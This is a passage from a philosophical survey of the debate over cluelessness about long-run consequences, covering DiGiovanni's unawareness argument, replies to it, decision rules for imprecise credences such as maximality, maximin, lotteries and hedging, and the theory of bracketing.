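The conceptual premise says that we shouldn't give acts precise expected values and that we needn't always have a best guess about which act is better. DiGiovanni needs both claims, because someone could refuse to name any number and still think that donating is probably better. His argument doesn't depend on representors, so a person who dislikes that way of modelling belief still has to answer it.

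He supports the empirical premise by arguing that what we know places few limits on what we haven't thought of. The hypotheses we have are also a biased sample, since people may tend to pursue the ones they find interesting. Dividing the future into smaller categories helps only up to a point, because the smallest categories anyone can work with still contain both very good and very bad futures.

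These difficulties arise both in judging whether a plan's goal is good and in judging whether the plan advances it. A campaign against nuclear weapons, for example, has good long-run effects only if a future with fewer of them is better overall and the campaign makes that future more likely. DiGiovanni's own worked example is a programme to make AI safer.

Which premise one rejects matters in practice. Someone who thinks we may ignore the effects we can't assess rejects the normative premise, and should arguably give priority to helping people soon. But a person who accepts that premise and thinks we can still form a best guess about long-run effects has to take every far-fetched consideration into account.

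### When a model is too coarse

A comparison fails DiGiovanni's test if its result depends on how we fill in the missing details and we have no good reason to prefer one way of filling them in. The donor's comparison fails if d could be anything from −1,000 to 1,000 but passes if d is between −50 and 50, even though she still doesn't know what the catch-all contains.

He thinks people can trust their judgement in most everyday decisions. Someone about to eat a sandwich can't list every possible consequence, but to think it deadly she would have to invent a mechanism that nothing in her experience supports. He argues that people can trust their judgement when they understand the relevant mechanisms well and have a record of success in similar cases. He thinks we have neither the understanding nor the record to judge an action's total consequences.

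DiGiovanni's evidence about the record comes from crucial considerations, Bostrom's term for considerations that would overturn a conclusion about what to do. Campaigners who try to help animals by persuading people to eat less beef will cause many more animals to suffer if people eat chicken instead, because it takes more than a hundred chickens to supply as much meat as one cow. In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and William MacAskill imagine people in the Middle Ages who wanted to benefit the distant future. They might have tried to spread Christianity, perhaps by force, without considering the benefits of science. DiGiovanni infers that we are probably missing considerations of similar importance.

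A participant in *AMA* doubted that such cases show unawareness. He remembered people discussing the problem of smaller animals years ago, and thought they had misjudged a risk they knew about. In his experience, altruists used to look hard for new crucial considerations and now mostly refine old ones. DiGiovanni replied that people often knew of a risk only in general terms, without knowing the specific ways it could happen, and so gave it too little weight.

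On this reply, the examples still stand but are less distinctive, since almost any underestimated risk would count as unawareness. The slowdown in discoveries isn't very reassuring either because, as another participant pointed out, we can learn little from a movement this young about effects over a thousand years. She suggested gunpowder as a better example, because the alchemists who discovered it were looking for eternal life.

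Even a long history of reversals would not show that our present conclusions are worthless. Suppose that five crucial considerations remain undiscovered, and that each has an independent 30 per cent chance of reversing whatever conclusion we hold at the time. Our present conclusion will turn out to be right if the number of reversals is even, and the probability of that is (1 + 0.4⁵)/2, or about 50.5 per cent. Someone with precise credences could still act on that. To reach suspended judgement, DiGiovanni has to add that we can't give the chance of reversal a precise value. If it might be 60 per cent, the probability that our present conclusion is right might be slightly less than one half. So the history supports the empirical premise only for someone who already accepts imprecision.

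### Cancelling out and ordinary uncertainty

Some critics reject the empirical premise because they think unknown effects cancel out in expectation. MacAskill says this about effects on who is born, and Greaves's pairing argument makes it reasonable there. DiGiovanni denies that it holds for everything we haven't thought of. Suppose a donor assumes that the effects she hasn't thought of cancel out in expectation, and then discovers an unexpected way for donations to do harm. She now has some reason to suspect that other undiscovered effects are harmful too. She may also have some reason to think the remaining ones are better than she had assumed, but nothing guarantees that the two reasons balance exactly.

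Assuming symmetry isn't shown to be wrong just because a later discovery would break it. A credence of one half is right for Joyce's coin before anyone tosses it, even though a single toss would change that credence. But donors have already made many such discoveries, so they are no longer in the position of someone with an untossed coin.

A questioner in *AMA* argued that any reason to expect an asymmetry must be something we have thought of, so we can weigh it like any other consideration. DiGiovanni answered that we can have general reasons to expect one, such as biases in how people come up with hypotheses, without having thought of any of the missing hypotheses. The questioner then asked whether how much those biases could matter should limit the range of reasonable values. It probably should, but the limit may not help a donor much, because if the missing outcomes are worth millions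 of units, even a slight bias could outweigh a benefit of 10 units.

Greaves and MacAskill object to the conceptual premise on different grounds, arguing that failing to consider some detailed possibilities is like lacking information about which possibility is actual. Either can lead to a worse choice, but neither makes the choice irrational given what the agent had to go on. DiGiovanni replies that under ordinary uncertainty we can say precisely which outcomes we are trading off, but under unawareness we can't.

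The contrast is less sharp than this suggests, because ordinary outcomes are coarse too. A doctor who weighs "recovery" against "complications" hasn't specified either in full. She can still choose well if the cases within each category are similar enough, or if she knows how common the different cases are. So Greaves and MacAskill are right that unawareness is not always a special problem. But they assume that the agent already has reasonable values for her coarse outcomes and the catch-all, and they don't explain how she could get them for the distant future.

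### Everyday choices and difficult questions

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, objects that even fairly simple decisions involve possibilities nobody has considered and effects nobody can model precisely. If we aren't clueless about those decisions, he says, it is unclear why we should be clueless about the impartial good. He is objecting to both the rejection of best guesses and the empirical premise. DiGiovanni replies that, by his test, everyday choices resemble impartial ones in kind but depend less on arbitrary details.

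In *AMA*, he also considered whether we would still be clueless if we had a good theory of, say, movements that try to shape powerful new technologies. He suspected we would, because the theory would have to cover an enormously complicated set of factors. But he said that enough information and reasoning would in principle end our cluelessness, even if nobody could observe the far future to check the results.

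That answer weakens an objection in the philosopher Richard Chappell's *Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness* (2026). Chappell accepts that it can be extremely hard to tell which act is best, but he thinks cluelessness goes much further, because it implies that nobody can realistically form a reasonable judgement however carefully they investigate. DiGiovanni's conclusion concerns the evidence we have now, and he allows that more evidence could change it.

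Chappell also says that DiGiovanni confuses the question of how we should settle on a credence with the question of which credence our evidence supports. There may be a single best-supported credence even if nobody can describe a reliable way to find it. This is possible, but it is little help to a donor who has no idea whether her own credence is the best-supported one.

Chappell also thinks we should be more confident that the conclusion is false than that all three premises are true. Someone who is 80 per cent confident of each premise, and treats them as independent, should be only about 51 per cent confident of all three. That doesn't show that the conclusion is false, so he needs a strong independent reason to reject it. He offers the example of nuclear war, which we can surely expect to be worse than peace. DiGiovanni replies to such arguments that nobody simply perceives which act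 has better total consequences. We would have to weigh the consequences, which are too complex for us to trust an intuition about the result.

A commenter imagined a counterpart of Chappell who shares his values but thinks nuclear war would be good because the survivors would be more peaceful, and asked why we should trust one of them rather than the other. Chappell answered that a sceptic can ask the same about induction, and that in both cases we have to judge the claims for ourselves. But almost nobody rejects induction, whereas informed people disagree about whether population growth is good in the long run. Their disagreement is a reason for doubt even if we reject general scepticism. DiGiovanni doesn't dispute that the immediate effects of nuclear war would be terrible, but they may also make it seem like a clearer case than it is.

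Chappell proposes that acts with good short-run effects are more likely to be good than bad in the long run. The commenter suspected that Chappell thinks humans currently do more harm to farmed animals than good to one another. If so, human extinction would have good short-run effects by his own account. Yet Chappell doesn't conclude that extinction would be good, so he must treat the correlation between short-run and long-run effects as one of many considerations, which a donor doesn't know how to weigh.

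His most promising argument may be the one against the normative premise. Saving someone's life is a reason to act, and not knowing what happens afterwards is not a reason to do the opposite. *Start with Reasons, Not Global Welfare*, a post from the same week, similarly denies that impartial reasons must depend on an estimate of global welfare. This argument isn't enough for someone who aims at the best total outcome, because a reason that concerns only one life doesn't tell her which act achieves that aim. The argument is more persuasive if impartial altruism is fundamentally concern for each individual.

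### Where the line falls

*The Train to Arbitraryland* (2026), a short story entered in the competition, concerns the boundary between models that are fine enough and models that are too coarse. The passengers want to get off before the train reaches a country where people's views about the impartial good are no better justified than the opposite views. Each station is a decision, and the decisions become steadily more realistic:

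- Not pressing a button that is certain to make humanity vanish.
- Stopping a superintelligent AI from trying to wipe out humanity.
- Stopping an American president from launching a nuclear first strike on Russia.
- Persuading the American government to stay in the Non-Proliferation Treaty.
- Trying to persuade it to take the risk of extinction from nuclear weapons more seriously.

Uncertainty grows as we consider more of an action's possible consequences. For example, a disaster that humanity survives might make it more careful, but a more worried government might also be quicker to retaliate. Someone experienced in thinking about such effects stops being able to judge which option is better well before the examples become as complicated as real decisions, but she admits that she can't say exactly where this happens.

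If we accept that extinction would be bad, the button is a counterexample to the claim that nobody could ever be justified in preferring one act to another on impartial grounds. DiGiovanni means something closer to the claim that people today are almost never justified in doing so, and the story distinguishes the two claims. A commenter objected that the button is an easy case only because its description includes its consequences. A real button would be harder to judge because its label might be false.

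The lack of an exact border is not a serious problem for DiGiovanni. No exact number of grains makes a heap, but a single grain is not a heap and a million grains can be. It is harder to explain why every real decision should lie beyond the border. Two bednet charities with identical long-run effects would be comparable under maximality, and the effects of some real charities may be nearly identical. DiGiovanni could reply that such charities would still employ different people and work in different places, and that any such difference might matter more than a small saving in cost. Whether it does in every case is a matter of judgement, and his argument is weaker for two similar charities than for charities with quite different aims.

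The competition attracted 76 essays. The winning essay accepted imprecise values but argued that they still rule out some acts. The judges awarded first and second prizes but withheld a separate prize of up to $50,000 for an outstanding answer, and that prize remains open. Their decision is weak evidence that the argument is sound, since DiGiovanni and Mogensen were two of the three judges.

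## Decision rules for acts of uncertain sign

A donor who can't rank two charities still has to do something with her money. Maximality may permit nearly all the options she started with, but other rules narrow the choice further. Several of them are attempts to make precise the idea of a robust act, one that does acceptably well whichever function she uses, but they differ in what they require of such an act.

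### Four rules on one example

Suppose a donor has three options. Act A helps people now and makes the future population larger, act B helps people now and makes it smaller, and act C helps a few people with no long-run effect. Function 1 favours a larger population, function 3 favours a smaller one, and function 2 is in between. The table gives each act's expected value compared with doing nothing.

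| Act | Function 1 | Function 2 | Function 3 | Lowest value | Midpoint of range | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 10 | −20 | −20 | 5 | 45 |
| B | −10 | 5 | 25 | −10 | 7.5 | 40 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 26 |

Maximality permits all three acts. Maximin selects the act whose lowest expected value is highest, which is C. Minimax regret selects the act whose largest regret is smallest, which is again C. An act's regret under a function is how far it falls short of the best act. Under function 1, A is best, with 30, so B has a regret of 40 and C a regret of 26. Ranking the acts by the midpoint of their lowest and highest expected values favours B, and ranking them by their highest value alone favours A.

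A donor can get a single answer from one of these rules while knowing very little. Troffaes (2018), in *Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities*, points out that maximin and the best-case rule usually select one act even when the agent is completely ignorant. Maximality is more sensible in this respect, because it permits fewer acts as the agent learns more.

The rules also differ in how much their verdicts depend on exactly which functions belong in the set, which the donor may be unable to say. B has the highest midpoint, but A would overtake it if A's highest value were 36 instead of 30, which would raise A's midpoint to 8. The best-case rule would switch from A to B if A's highest value fell by just over 5. C leads by 14 under both maximin and minimax regret, so small changes don't affect those verdicts. But C does well on both because the example stipulates that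 it is worth 4 under every function. A real charity has long-run effects too, and if C's lowest value could be anything from 4 to −50, maximin would give no clear answer.

### Shared effects and extra options

Two changes to the example make some of these rules look worse. The first adds an event that will happen whichever act the donor chooses and is worth 30 under function 1 and nothing under the others, so every act's value under function 1 rises by 30. The second keeps the original values but adds an act D, worth −50, 0 and 50 under the three functions.

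| Rule | Original choice | With the shared effect | With act D available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin | C | B | C |
| Minimax regret | C | C | B |
| Midpoint | B | A | B |
| Best case | A | A | D |

The shared effect doesn't change how the acts compare under any function, but it does change how maximin and the midpoint rule rank them. So a donor who uses either rule can't rely on Greaves's point that agents need to estimate only the difference between two acts. She would need to estimate the expected value of everything that happens, including what she can't influence.

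She could avoid this by measuring every act against a fixed baseline, as the first table does with doing nothing, but then maximin's choice depends on the baseline. If she measures the acts against A, then A scores 0 under every function while B and C each score below 0 under some function, so maximin picks A. If she measures them against B, it picks B. When no act is better than another under every function, maximin picks whichever act is the baseline. Someone who cares only about consequences has no obvious reason to use doing nothing as the baseline.

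Minimax regret avoids the problem of shared effects, because adding the same amount to every act's value leaves the regrets unchanged. But the act it selects depends on which options are listed. Adding act D makes the rule select B instead of C, even though it doesn't select D. This is awkward for a donor who can't list everything she might do with her money.

### Preferences that come in degrees

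Vinding's alternative to maximality builds on midpoints. He lets one act be better than another to a degree between −1 and 1. If one act is better under every function, the degree is 1. Otherwise, his illustrative formula for comparing two acts is

degree = (midpoint of the first − midpoint of the second) / (half-width of the first + half-width of the second),

where the half-width is half the distance between an act's lowest and highest expected values. In the original example, B is better than C to degree (7.5 − 4) / (17.5 + 0) = 0.2, and better than A to degree (7.5 − 5) / (17.5 + 25), or about 0.06.

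The formula needs only the ends of each range, unless one act is better throughout, and its result changes smoothly as those ends move. If A's highest value rises from 30 to 36, the degree to which B is better than A falls from about 0.06 to about −0.01. This is more natural than maximality's jump from no preference to full preference. Still, a donor who gives all her money to the better act would switch from B to A, so some of the arbitrariness returns when she has to choose. Vinding would let the degree guide how much she gives to an act, which reduces the problem if she can divide her money.

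Clifton, one of the competition's judges, doubted that the rule would guide many real choices, because he thought the boundaries of our representors are too fuzzy. Suppose a donation has a direct benefit of 10 and long-run effects worth anything from −1 million to +1 million. Compared with doing nothing, the donation is better to degree 10 / 1,000,000, or 0.00001. If the lower end of the range were just 20 units lower, the degree would be zero. To be sure that the donation was better to any degree, the donor would have to know the ends of a range two million units wide almost exactly.

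Vinding thinks the arguments for some strategies are much stronger than the arguments against them. If that is true, it answers the worry for those strategies, but it is a claim about the evidence, and the formula does not support it.

Clifton also objected to the rule's sensitivity to shared effects. Vinding answered that the comparison concerns our expectations about total outcomes, which shared effects can change. This seems a weak defence when the shared effect adds the same amount to both acts under every function. Clifton suggested taking the midpoint of the differences between two acts instead. Shared effects then cancel out, but the rule can rank acts in a circle. If three acts are worth (1, 1, −4), (−2, 3, −2) and (0, 0, 0) under three functions, the first beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first.

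### Lotteries that beat the safe act

Act C looked like the robust choice in the first table, but no function makes it the best act. A is best under functions 1 and 2, and B is best under function 3. Suppose the donor holds a lottery that gives A a probability of 0.4 and B a probability of 0.6. Its expected values are

- function 1: 0.4 × 30 + 0.6 × (−10) = 6
- function 2: 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 5 = 7
- function 3: 0.4 × (−20) + 0.6 × 25 = 7.

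The lottery is better than C under all three, so even maximality now rules C out. Once the lottery is available, maximin and minimax regret also rank it above C.

Troffaes gives a similar example, in which a coin's chance of landing heads is between 28 and 70 per cent. Maximin picks a bet that pays 2.35 whichever way the coin lands. Another bet pays 4 on tails and nothing on heads, and a third pays 3 on heads and 2 on tails. Choosing the second bet with a probability of 20 per cent and the third with a probability of 80 per cent gives an expected payoff of 2.4 either way. He takes this as a reason to prefer E-admissibility, a stricter rule that permits an act only if it has the highest expected value under at least one of the probability functions.

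Elliott Thornley's *Challenging the unawareness argument with third actions and mixed actions*, the winning essay in the EA Forum's August 2026 competition, turns this into an objection to DiGiovanni. Thornley's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. If one act is better than another under every function in our representor, we are justified in preferring it.
2. If an act is best under no function, some lottery over other acts is better than it under every function.
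3. Some acts available to us are best under no function.
4. So we are justified in preferring some acts to others, even if our credences are very imprecise.

The second step is a mathematical result that holds only under certain conditions. One is that the representor includes the weighted averages of its functions. Suppose A were worth −40 under function 3 instead of −20. C would still not be best under any of the three functions, but no lottery between A and B would beat it under all of them. Any lottery that gave A enough probability to beat C under function 1 would be worse than C under function 3. If we add the averages, C is no longer a counterexample, because it is best under at least one of them. With weights of 0.61 on function 1 and 0.39 on function 3, A is worth 2.7, B is worth 3.65, and C is worth 4.

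The third step is harder to establish. Thornley's example is a $5 donation to Make-A-Wish. Reflecting on our present evidence could hardly convince anyone that $5 is better than both $4.99 and $5.01, so he concluded that no function makes $5 the best choice. A commenter pointed out that $5 might tie with the other two and so still be among the best. Thornley accepted that his test fails and instead asked directly whether reflection could lead us to rank an act highest, which he admits is much harder to check.

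He may still be right about Make-A-Wish, since the functions that rank it above bednets probably rank family planning even higher. If a suitable lottery exists, his argument answers Mogensen's objection that maximality could permit donating to Make-A-Wish.

The donor may know that some lottery is better without knowing which one. In the original example, a lottery beats C only if it gives A a probability between 0.35 and about 0.47. If A's value under function 3 might be −30, the upper limit falls to about 0.38. With thousands of options and vague boundaries, she could not work out the right probabilities.

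Thornley's practical rule avoids that calculation. He holds that it is wrong to choose an act that is best under no function, and permissible to choose one that alone is best under some function. To find a permissible act, the donor can take the credences she would state if forced to name numbers, and choose the act with the highest expected value. This works well when the edges of her set are vague, because she needs only one function that clearly belongs in it. Using the rule to exclude an act is much harder, because she would have to show that no function in the set makes it best.

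Clifton's main objection is that being best under one function is weak support for an act, because the same act may be terrible under another. Act A, for example, is best under function 1 but does serious harm under function 3. Clifton also thinks that if common-sense morality strongly favours C, then C should at least be permissible for a donor who takes both common-sense morality and consequentialism into account. Thornley agrees that it can be, but still thinks C is wrong if only consequences matter. Their disagreement is more about how much weight to give the mathematics than about the mathematics itself.

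Clifton also dislikes preferring a lottery to C when neither possible result is preferable to C. Once the lottery has selected A, the donor has no preference between A and C, so she may wonder why she should go through with A. Elga raised the same problem of sticking to plans with Sally's bets.

### Hedging one act with another

A donor who can divide her money doesn't need a lottery. If the value of each act is proportional to the money spent on it, giving 40 per cent to A and 60 per cent to B also yields 6, 7 and 7. Neither act on its own is better than doing nothing under every function, but any split that gives A between about 25 and 56 per cent is. The donor carries out both parts, so she never learns that only one of them will happen.

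Hedging works only if she knows how the two acts' effects are related. In the earlier example, bednets and family planning each did 10 units of direct good, and their long-run effects of 1,000 units cancelled exactly. If the sizes of those effects could differ by 5 per cent, up to 50 units of good or harm would remain, and the total would lie between −30 and +70. She can be sure of doing good only if the effects cancel to within 2 per cent. So she can hedge without knowing whether population growth is good, but she must know the relative size of the two effects quite precisely.

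Each act also has effects that the other doesn't offset. A family-planning charity may offset the effect of bednets on population without offsetting their effects on health services or political institutions. The donor could add more charities to cover these, but each would bring its own side effects. Hedging is much more useful against harms with a known mechanism than against harms nobody has thought of.

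### Testing plans over many scenarios

Policy analysts have developed methods for choosing plans when they don't trust any single set of probabilities. Thorstad's *Institutional Decision-Making Heuristics* gives the example of the Thames Estuary 2100 Project, which had to decide how high London's flood wall should be to last until 2100. A wall that was too low could lead to catastrophic flooding, and one that was too high would waste taxpayers' money.

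In robust decision making, analysts use a computer model to test a candidate plan in many scenarios, which might combine different sea levels, storms and costs. They look for what the failures have in common, change the plan to deal with them, and test it again. They then compare the resulting plans by their cost and the range of scenarios in which each performs acceptably.

Robust decision making replaces probabilities with a list of scenarios and a standard of acceptable performance, and the choice of either can determine the answer. If we treat the three functions in the first table as scenarios and count any result above zero as acceptable, C passes in all three, and A and B pass in two each. If an acceptable result has to be at least 5, C passes in none. The count also depends on how finely we divide the scenarios. Splitting scenario 1 into three versions would make A acceptable in four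 scenarios out of five and B in only two. Analysts still have to decide which scenarios are plausible enough to include, even though the method has no representor with vague edges.

These problems are manageable for a flood wall because engineers understand how water levels cause flooding, know what failure would look like, and care mainly about London. A donor who wants to compare total consequences has no model that covers them, and she may disagree with others about which results count as failures. The method can still reveal a plan's weaknesses, but a plan that passes every test could still have weaknesses that nobody thought to test for.

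Holden Karnofsky's advice to weigh many weak arguments, rather than rely on a single chain of reasoning, has a similar appeal. If five independent arguments each have a 60 per cent chance of being right, the majority will be right about 68 per cent of the time. A mistake in one argument is also less likely to change the conclusion.

But following the majority of several weak arguments works only if each argument is better than chance and they don't share the same mistakes. If the reliability of each argument could be anywhere from 40 to 60 per cent, combining them widens the range, and the majority's reliability could be anywhere from 32 to 68 per cent. The method is sensible for questions where such arguments have tended to be right, but a donor has no comparable record for effects over a thousand years.

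### Rules of thumb for everyday decisions

All these rules take too much work to use for most decisions. Thorstad and Mogensen (2020), in *Heuristics for clueless agents*, consider someone deciding whether to get up early. She might get more done, and there is a tiny chance that this changes the course of history. If long-run effects make up nearly all of an act's expected value, she doesn't know which option is better, and modelling the effects would take years longer than she has to decide.

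They reject several quick solutions. Gathering evidence first makes the decision even more demanding, and the donor is as clueless about the effects of gathering evidence as about anything else. Naming precise probabilities would make the choice depend on whether getting up early prevents a catastrophe with a probability of 10⁻¹⁶ or getting up late prevents one with a probability of 10⁻¹⁴, a difference nobody can detect. Treating very small probabilities as zero runs into the same difficulty, because the cut-off would have to be well below one in a thousand, and nobody can tell whether the relevant probabilities fall above or below it.

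Thorstad and Mogensen propose to assess how people decide as well as what they choose. They argue that it can be rational to use a heuristic (a simple procedure that leaves out some of the available information) that simplifies or ignores long-term effects, even if those effects account for most of what is at stake. Such a heuristic doesn't need a representor, so the vagueness of a representor's edges doesn't affect it.

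Relying on heuristics is a convincing answer to the complaint that taking the long run seriously makes ordinary life impossible, because people shouldn't have to model the distant future to make everyday decisions. But this answer may not help an impartial altruist choose which heuristics to use. If a good heuristic is one that leads to better total consequences, she is also clueless about which heuristics are good. She can judge them by their results over periods she can observe, but then she needs some reason to let those results guide her.

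Thorstad and Mogensen think that large-scale decisions about the long-term future should be difficult and demanding, and that some degree of paralysis may be appropriate in making them. A donor deciding whether to spend her fortune on changing the next thousand years can't ignore long-run effects just because she ignores them in everyday decisions.

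## Bracketing the effects one cannot assess

Heuristics let people ignore long-run effects because working them out takes too much effort. A more radical proposal would let a donor ignore some of these effects even when the decision is a major one and she has plenty of time. Kollin, Clifton and colleagues (2025), in *Bracketing Cluelessness*, start from a common intuition about the choice between funding bednets and funding Make-A-Wish treats. The nets clearly do more for the children who receive them than the treats do. The donor can't tell which donation is better for future generations, but it seems odd that this ignorance should override her reason to save a child's life. Bracketing means setting aside the people for whom she can't tell which act is better, and choosing by the effects on everyone else.

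In a slightly altered version of their example, bednets give one child 10 units of welfare and a treat from Make-A-Wish gives another child 1. Future generations are worth −100 if natural resources run out and +50 if they don't. The chance that resources run out is 0.3 if the money goes to Make-A-Wish, but anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8 if it goes to bednets, because the donor can't tell how a larger population would affect resources.

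| Who gains or loses | Expected value of bednets minus Make-A-Wish |
|---|---|
| Child at risk of malaria | +10 |
| Child awaiting a treat | −1 |
| Future generations | −75 to +15 |
| Everyone | −66 to +24 |

Maximality permits either donation. Bracketing leaves out future generations and recommends the nets, which are better for the two children by 9 units.

Kollin and colleagues' bednet example doesn't work with the range of credences they give, 0.3 to 0.8. At 0.3 the nets are neither better nor worse for future generations, and at every higher credence they are worse. The donor therefore can't set future generations aside, and bracketing gives no verdict. The mistake is easy to fix, but it shows that bracketing shares the sensitivity to small changes that Vinding criticises in maximality. If the range started at 0.29 instead of 0.3, bracketing would clearly recommend buying nets, because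 a possible loss of 75 units would no longer count against them.

### Why bracketing differs from assuming zero

Bracketing long-run effects can lead to different choices from assuming that they cancel out in expectation. Suppose the donor discovers a new way for bednets to harm future generations, worth −10 in expectation. If she had assumed that the long-run effects came to zero, the nets would now be worse overall by 1 unit. If she had instead used the range in the table, it would shift to between −85 and +5. She still couldn't tell which donation was better for future generations, so she would bracket those effects and still buy nets.

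The two also involve different beliefs. Someone who assumes that the long-run effects come to zero thinks that nets have better total consequences in expectation. A donor who brackets doesn't think this, and may regard the question as unanswerable. *Bracketing cluelessness* (Clifton, 2025), an informal overview of the theory, stresses that bracketing is a different account of what altruists should do, not a shortcut for maximising expected value. Bracketing also doesn't discount effects for being distant in time, since a donor can be clueless about an effect next year and confident about one in a century.

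DiGiovanni helped to develop the theory but doubts that its verdicts carry as much moral weight as they would if the other effects really did cancel, because he still cares about those effects and thinks they include reasons on both sides. *Bottom-Up Bracketing* (Impartial Partially, 2026), a pseudonymous entry in the EA Forum's cluelessness competition, replies that this reasoning would also reduce the moral weight of ordinary decisions under risk. If saving a life also has an even chance of doing enormous good or enormous harm in the long run, the actual long-run effect will be huge and may well be bad, but the rescue is no less urgent. This comparison only partly answers the doubt, because with even chances and equal stakes the rescuer can say that her act has higher total expected value, and a donor who brackets can't. If the donor aims at the best total, DiGiovanni's doubt seems justified.

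The philosopher Brian Hedden raises a further doubt. When the reasons for and against an act on one person's behalf don't exactly balance, a small benefit to someone else can't serve as a tiebreaker. Kollin and colleagues reply that this assumes a way of weighing reasons that they dispute. They are right that Hedden's point doesn't refute them, but their case then depends heavily on intuitions about examples like the bednets.

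### Bottom-up and top-down bracketing

Kollin and colleagues define two forms of bracketing. Both apply the same test as maximality, but to one person or group at a time instead of to everyone together. The comparison between two acts is determinate for a person or group if one act is at least as good for them under every probability function and better under some, or if the acts are equally good for them under every function.

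- In bottom-up bracketing, the donor checks each person separately, sets aside everyone for whom the comparison is indeterminate, and compares the acts by the total for the rest.
- In top-down bracketing, she looks for groups whose combined comparison is determinate and which she can't enlarge without losing that. She prefers an act if it is at least as good for every such group and better for at least one.

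Top-down bracketing gives no verdict when the largest groups disagree, and bottom-up bracketing gives none when the remaining people have conflicting interests and the donor can't tell whose are larger.

The two forms agree about the bednets, but they can conflict. In the following case, the chance of state 1 is between 0.2 and 0.8, and the figures show how much better act A is than act B.

| | State 1 | State 2 | Range of expected difference |
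|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | +10 | −8 | −4.4 to +6.4 |
| Person 2 | −6 | +12 | −2.4 to +8.4 |
| Person 3 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| All three | +3 | +3 | +3 |

The comparison is indeterminate for persons 1 and 2, so bottom-up bracketing sets them aside and favors B, which is better for person 3. Yet A is better by 3 in total in every state. Top-down bracketing favors A, because the comparison is determinate for all three people together. Kollin and colleagues prefer the top-down form for this reason. It never contradicts maximality when maximality ranks one act above another, and it adds verdicts only where maximality gives none.

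Using the bottom-up form only when the overall total is indeterminate does not solve the problem. If we add a fourth person, who gains 50 from A in state 1 and loses 50 in state 2, the overall total becomes indeterminate. The amended rule then bases its choice on person 3 again and picks B, although A is still better by 3 for the first three people taken together. Top-down bracketing excludes only the fourth person and picks A.

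Top-down bracketing has its own oddity, which appears if we add a fourth person who, like person 3, loses 1 from A. We can split the four people into two pairs, each containing one of these two losers. In each pair the comparison is determinate only for the loser, so top-down bracketing favours B for both pairs. Yet it favours A for all four people together, because A is then better by 2 in either state. Kollin and colleagues accept this result because what persons 1 and 2 stand to gain becomes clear only when the donor considers them together.

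*Impartial Partially* argues that it is a mistake to consider them together. On this view, an altruist's reasons come from individual people. Person 3 would object to act A, which is certain to make her worse off. Given what the donor believes, Persons 1 and 2 have no objection to either act. Since one person objects to A and nobody objects to B, the donor should choose B.

The essay supports this with a case from Kagan about infinitely many people, one at every whole-number level of welfare, positive and negative. If each of them gains 100 units, everyone is better off, but the overall pattern is the same because there is still exactly one person at every level. The case is persuasive, but everyone in it gains for certain. It shows that altruists should notice how each person fares, and they can do that while still counting people whose gains and losses are uncertain.

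Bottom-up bracketing also has trouble with the three-person case by its own standard. It implies that the donor should choose B now. But if she learned which state was actual, every comparison would become determinate and, as she already knows, bottom-up bracketing would imply that she should choose A, whichever state it was.

Aldred and Tremlett report that the essay shared second place with Vinding's. DiGiovanni said it had moved him towards the bottom-up form. Mogensen was less convinced, because the result depends on how one picks people out. In the three-person case, one can call whoever gains from A "the winner" and whichever of persons 1 and 2 loses from it "the loser". The winner gains 10 or 12 and the loser loses 6 or 8, so both comparisons are determinate, and bottom-up bracketing now counts everyone and favours A. The natural reply is that "the winner" is a description that fits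 different people in different states, rather than a person. That reply works for people the donor can point to, but she knows future people only by descriptions.

### Rankings that go in a circle

Both forms of bracketing can rank three acts in a circle. This case comes from Kollin and colleagues, with the chance of state 1 again between 0.2 and 0.8:

| Act | Person 1 | Person 2 in state 1 | Person 2 in state 2 |
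|---|---|---|---|
| X | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| Y | 1 | 20 | 2 |
| Z | 0 | 10 | 20 |

It is indeterminate whether X or Y is better for person 2, so only the effects on person 1 count, and bracketing ranks X above Y. It ranks Y above Z for the same reason. But it ranks Z above X, because Z is better for person 2 in both states, by more than person 1 loses. The ranking is circular because the effects on person 2 count in the last comparison but not in the first two.

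For a donor who faces all three acts at once, Kollin and colleagues suggest a rule from voting theory. It forbids an act only if some other act beats it and everything it beats. The rule forbids none of the acts in the circle, so she may choose any of them. This avoids contradiction, but it means bracketing doesn't help her choose.

Circles also seem to expose her to a money pump. Suppose she holds X and can swap it for a slightly worse version. If she declines, she can swap X for Y, and if she declines that too, for Z. Reasoning backwards, she sees that she would take Z at the last step and would therefore take Y at the step before, so her first choice is effectively between the worse version of X and Y. Bracketing ranks even the worse version above Y, so she takes it, although she could have kept X.

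Kollin and colleagues reply that she should judge whole plans in two stages. She first considers only total consequences and discards any plan that would have her choose an outcome worse under every function than another she could still reach. This removes the plans ending in X and in its worse version, because Z is better than either by at least 6 units in total. She then applies bracketing to the two remaining plans, which end in Y and Z, and chooses Y for person 1's sake.

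Because the first stage removes every plan that ends in a sure loss, nobody can money-pump her. But she has to choose Y over the worse version of X, although bracketing ranks that version above Y when she compares only those two. Her choice depends on Z having been available, even though she never takes it. This is a real drawback, though people with imprecise credences already accept a similar one when they let past options affect what they do. Kollin and colleagues are not confident that their rule is the best one for sequences of choices, and they suspect that it handles choices about gathering information badly.

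### People, moments or places

So far the units have been individual people, except for "future generations", which grouped together everyone born later. Treating each future person as a separate unit creates a problem that isn't visible in the bednet example. A donation changes who is conceived, so many future people will exist only if the donor gives, and many others only if she doesn't.

Suppose a donor can buy bednets that would do 8 units of good for a living child. Ana would have a happy life worth 50 units, but she can exist only if the donor buys the nets, and then her chance of existing is between 0.1 and 0.3. Ben's prospects are the same, except that he can exist only if the donor doesn't buy them. If not existing counts as zero, buying the nets is better for Ana by 5 to 15 units and worse for Ben by 5 to 15. It is determinate which option is better for each person, so bottom-up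 bracketing keeps all three. The total effect then lies between −2 and +18 units, which gives no verdict. Top-down bracketing gives no verdict either, because buying the nets is better for one group, the child and Ana, and worse for another, Ben alone. In reality there would be vast numbers of people like Ana and Ben, and the child's 8 units would matter even less.

Using regions of space and time as the units, instead of people, avoids this problem. If Ana and Ben would live in the same place at the same time, the donor can treat that place and time as one unit. The effect on it lies between −10 and +10, so she sets it aside and buys the nets for the child's sake. Clifton thinks using regions is much more likely than using people to give practical guidance. But an altruist cares about Ana and Ben rather than the place where one of them might live, and Clifton admits that regions don't seem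 to matter morally.

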